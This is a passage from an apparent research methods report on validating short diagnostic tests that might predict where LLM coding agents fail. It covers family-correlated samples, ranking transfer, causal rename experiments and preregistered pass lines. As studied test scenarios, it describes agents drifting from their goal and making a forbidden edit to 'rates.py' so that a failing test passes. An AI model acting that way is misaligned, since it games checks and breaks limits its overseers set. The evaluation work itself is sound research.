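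The discriminant argument depends on the comparison that needs the most models. Forty independent models would be enough only to detect a single correlation of about 0.43 or more.

Models of one family are not independent, which makes the position worse. If each family has m models, a study of n models is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

independent ones. Here a and b show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how alike relatives are in their test scores and in their agent results. With both at 0.8, 85 models from 17 families of five are worth 24 independent models. Forty models from 20 families of two are also worth 24. The group therefore gains more by adding developers than by adding versions.

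Studies disagree about how similar related models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more mistakes than other models do, and that accurate models also share more mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, nearly all models erred on the same questions, and related models were not distinguishably more alike. Both studies measure whether two models fail the same questions, but the formula depends on whether related models have similar overall test scores and similar failure rates as agents. The group can estimate that from its own data.

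Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, allowed for the problem by resampling whole families at random many times and recalculating the correlations each time to see how much they varied. The group should do the same, and should also repeat the analysis leaving out each developer in turn.

### What thousands of runs can add

Running each model more times makes its measured failure rate more precise, which keeps noise from hiding a real correlation, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few models. If a study tested 18 models a million times each and found a correlation of 0.45, the 95% confidence interval would still be −0.02 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. The relationship they found looked very strong until they left out one model at a time.

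Detailed records do allow other forecasts. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, took public records of which agents had solved which coding tasks and estimated an ability for each model, an ability for each harness and a difficulty for each task:

chance of success = σ(model + harness − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The researchers then forecast results for model and harness pairings that were missing from the data. On SWE-bench Verified the AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a forecast based on each task's average success rate. But the method works only if some other agents in the data used that model and others used that harness, so it can't forecast results for a new model, which is when a developer would most want a short test.

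The formula also implies that a harness helps every model equally, so changing the harness never reorders the models. Yet the ten models that Yu and colleagues ran with and without their harness did change order. The group can check whether a harness helps some models more than others by adding the interference score, multiplied by a weight b, inside the brackets and letting b differ between harnesses. If b is clearly above zero in the plain harness and close to zero in the other, the second harness is doing what the tested ability did in the plain one. If b is close to zero in both, the test was probably irrelevant to these tasks.

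### Whether a ranking carries over to new tasks

No diagnostic can predict a ranking of agents that changes with every new set of tasks, so the group has to know how stable its own criterion is. Patel and colleagues propose measuring this with predictive validity, which they define more narrowly than psychologists do, as the rank correlation between agents' performance on a leaderboard's tasks and their performance on other tasks.

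Researchers could use three increasingly hard tests. In the first, they hold back a random part of a benchmark. In the second, they rank agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. In the third, they change the tasks without changing the right answers, for example by rewording a request, renaming a machine or adding irrelevant information.

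There is little evidence so far. In a competition with 149 teams, the public and hidden rankings of 20 planning entries correlated at 0.69, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.87. Those 20 entries had only eight different public scores, so many of them tied. For execution, the rankings correlated at −0.13 across 13 entries, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too few entries to show whether the rankings are related.

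Patel and colleagues state in advance what would change their minds, which makes their proposal useful here. They think current leaderboards transfer poorly, and they expect correlations below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. They also expect the three best agents to drop out of the top five in at least a tenth of the random splits. They plan to run a pilot first. If the pilot's rankings on used and held-back tasks correlate above 0.95 for all three agent designs, they will weaken their claim. If the correlations are between 0.65 and 0.95, they will run the full study, and if they are below 0.65, they think a smaller study would be enough. They have published this rule but have not yet run the pilot.

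The last part of the rule is risky because rankings also disagree when each agent attempts too few tasks, so a noisy pilot would look like strong support for the claim. The group can avoid this by running the same 30 tasks twice and correlating the two rankings. If that correlation is only 0.7, a correlation of 0.65 with new tasks means that changing the tasks made almost no difference. The repeated runs also give a realistic upper limit on how well a diagnostic could predict the rankings.

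### More old names in a record of the same length

All the comparisons so far are between models, which differ in many ways. To test whether interference is a cause, the group changes the interference inside a job and keeps the model the same. Adding irrelevant text, as Patel and colleagues suggest, would not isolate the effect of interference, because it also makes the record longer.

In one version of the date-library job, the script renames 25 functions once each. In the other, it renames only five of those functions, five times each. In both versions, the agent later has to call those five functions but never the other 20. Both contain 25 renamings and about the same amount of text, and the last renaming of each of the five functions comes at the same step, so the current names are equally recent. The versions differ only in how many outdated names each of the five functions has, which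 is one in the first version and five in the second.

If outdated names cause errors, the agent should make more wrong calls in the version with five old names per function. The group also needs to check in the trajectories that the agent read the old names. An agent that searches the code before every call will do equally well in both versions, which would show that interference does not limit it in this harness.

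This experiment needs many runs but few models. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% error rate with 80% power takes about 435 calls per version, or 87 runs of five calls each. Errors in one run tend to occur together, so the number actually needed is higher. A group with a small budget could therefore answer the causal question for one model, but not the question about rankings.

With more models, the group can check whether the diagnostic identifies the models in which the old names cause the most extra errors. The extra errors are the difference between two results from the same model, so general ability largely cancels out. If they are about equal in every model, interference is a real cause of failure but doesn't help in choosing between models.

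The same method works for the other diagnostics. To test state tracking, the group can vary how many of the 35 files turn up late. To test goal maintenance, it can vary how easily a forbidden edit would fix the failing test. Ye's scheduling sessions already included this kind of change within an agent's task, when the working tools changed without notice.

### Training a model to ignore old values

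Another way to test for a cause is to improve the tested ability and see whether the agent makes fewer errors. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) describes a training method that could be used for this. A small added network estimates which stored entries have been replaced by later ones, and the model gives those entries less weight when it answers.

Xie tested the method on a toy model with about 793,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models that run agents. After training, the model recalled the latest of five values 99.5% of the time, the latest of ten 97% of the time, and the latest of 30 only 16.5% of the time. The same model without the method stayed below 10% throughout. It was right only 8% of the time even when there was a single value and nothing to forget, so it had hardly learned to recall values. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the gain came from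 resisting interference. Xie did not test agents, but lists them among future work.

To use the method as an experiment, the group needs an open model that can already work as an agent. It trains one copy on streams in which values are overwritten and, to control for the effect of extra training, another on streams of the same length in which nothing changes. The group then gives both copies an interference test and runs them as agents. The test uses a different format from the training material, because a model can learn a test format without getting better at anything else.

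If outdated-name errors fall in the first copy and syntax mistakes do not, interference was limiting the agent. If every kind of error falls, the training probably made the model better in general. If the test score rises and the agent's errors stay the same, that is evidence against the claim that this weakness causes failures, at least for that harness. The group should also check whether the training causes new errors, because a model that has learned to rely on the latest entry might be more likely to overlook a rule from the beginning of the run, such as the one about `rates.py`.

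One training run per copy is not enough, because chance affects the result. Repeating the training with a different random seed shows how much, but it does not produce an independent model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of two judge models trained from the same base with different seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

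### Questions in the middle of a run

To catch weaknesses that develop only late in a run, researchers can copy the run at steps 50, 100 and 150 and question the agent in the copies, as Ding and colleagues did. Asking in the original run would remind the agent of the thing being tested.

The group asks the agent questions about the job itself, such as what the date function is now called, how many files remain, and which file the agent must not edit. The group also asks for one sum as a control. It then checks whether the agent makes the matching error, such as editing the forbidden file, within the next 30 steps of the original run. It compares runs by the same model on the same job, so neither general capability nor the choice of job can explain a difference. If the agent also gets the sum wrong before an error, the record may have become too confusing for any task.

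Menon and colleagues found that a model can name its goal and still drift from it, so the group should also let some copies continue to a point where a forbidden change to `rates.py` would fix a failing test, and repeat this 20 times from the same saved step. The share of copies that make the change is a direct estimate of the risk at that step.

If a model's answers at step 150 predict errors but a fresh model's answers to the same questions do not, the diagnostics measure something relevant at the wrong time. Developers would then need to test models with a long record already in context, which takes more compute than a short test but less than full runs.

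### Which results would count

The group writes down its analysis and publishes it before the first agent run. For each claim it chooses a measure and a line. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval lies above the line and fails if the whole interval lies below. Anything else leaves it undecided. These lines are one reasonable choice:

| Claim | Measure | Line |
|---|---|---|
| The test ranks models as agent results do | Correlation with the matching failure in the plain harness | 0.3 |
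| It adds information | Cut in forecast error beyond benchmarks, size and the control task | 10% |
| The weakness causes failures | Rise in wrong calls with five old names instead of one | 5 percentage points |
| The weakness causes failures | Drop in wrong calls after training, compared with the other copy | one quarter |

A test with a correlation of 0.3 puts about 60% of pairs of models in the right order, which is little better than chance. The threshold for added information is low because benchmarks already explain most of the variation. In Zhu's analysis, cutting the remaining error by a tenth would raise the share of variation explained only from 77% to about 79%. The claim that the tests add information should also be rejected if the bold correlations in the table of diagnostics and failures are no higher than the rest.

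The ranking claim is hard to refute under these rules. With 40 independent models, it passes if the observed correlation is at least 0.56, but it fails only if the correlation is zero or negative. With 85 models, it passes at 0.48 or above and fails at 0.09 or below. A correlation of 0.2 in a small study therefore does not show that the diagnostics are useless.

The final check uses models built after the group chose its tests and weights. Hou and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the limits of their work. The group gives each new model the short tests, publishes a forecast of its failure rates and only then runs it as an agent, in the same versions of both harnesses. With fifteen new models, the interval for a correlation of 0.6 would still run from 0.13 to 0.85, so the group has to keep adding models for longer than a year if too few developers release new ones. It also has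 to be able to make the jobs harder, for instance with more renamings, because newer models may avoid all the planted errors, which would leave no failures to forecast.
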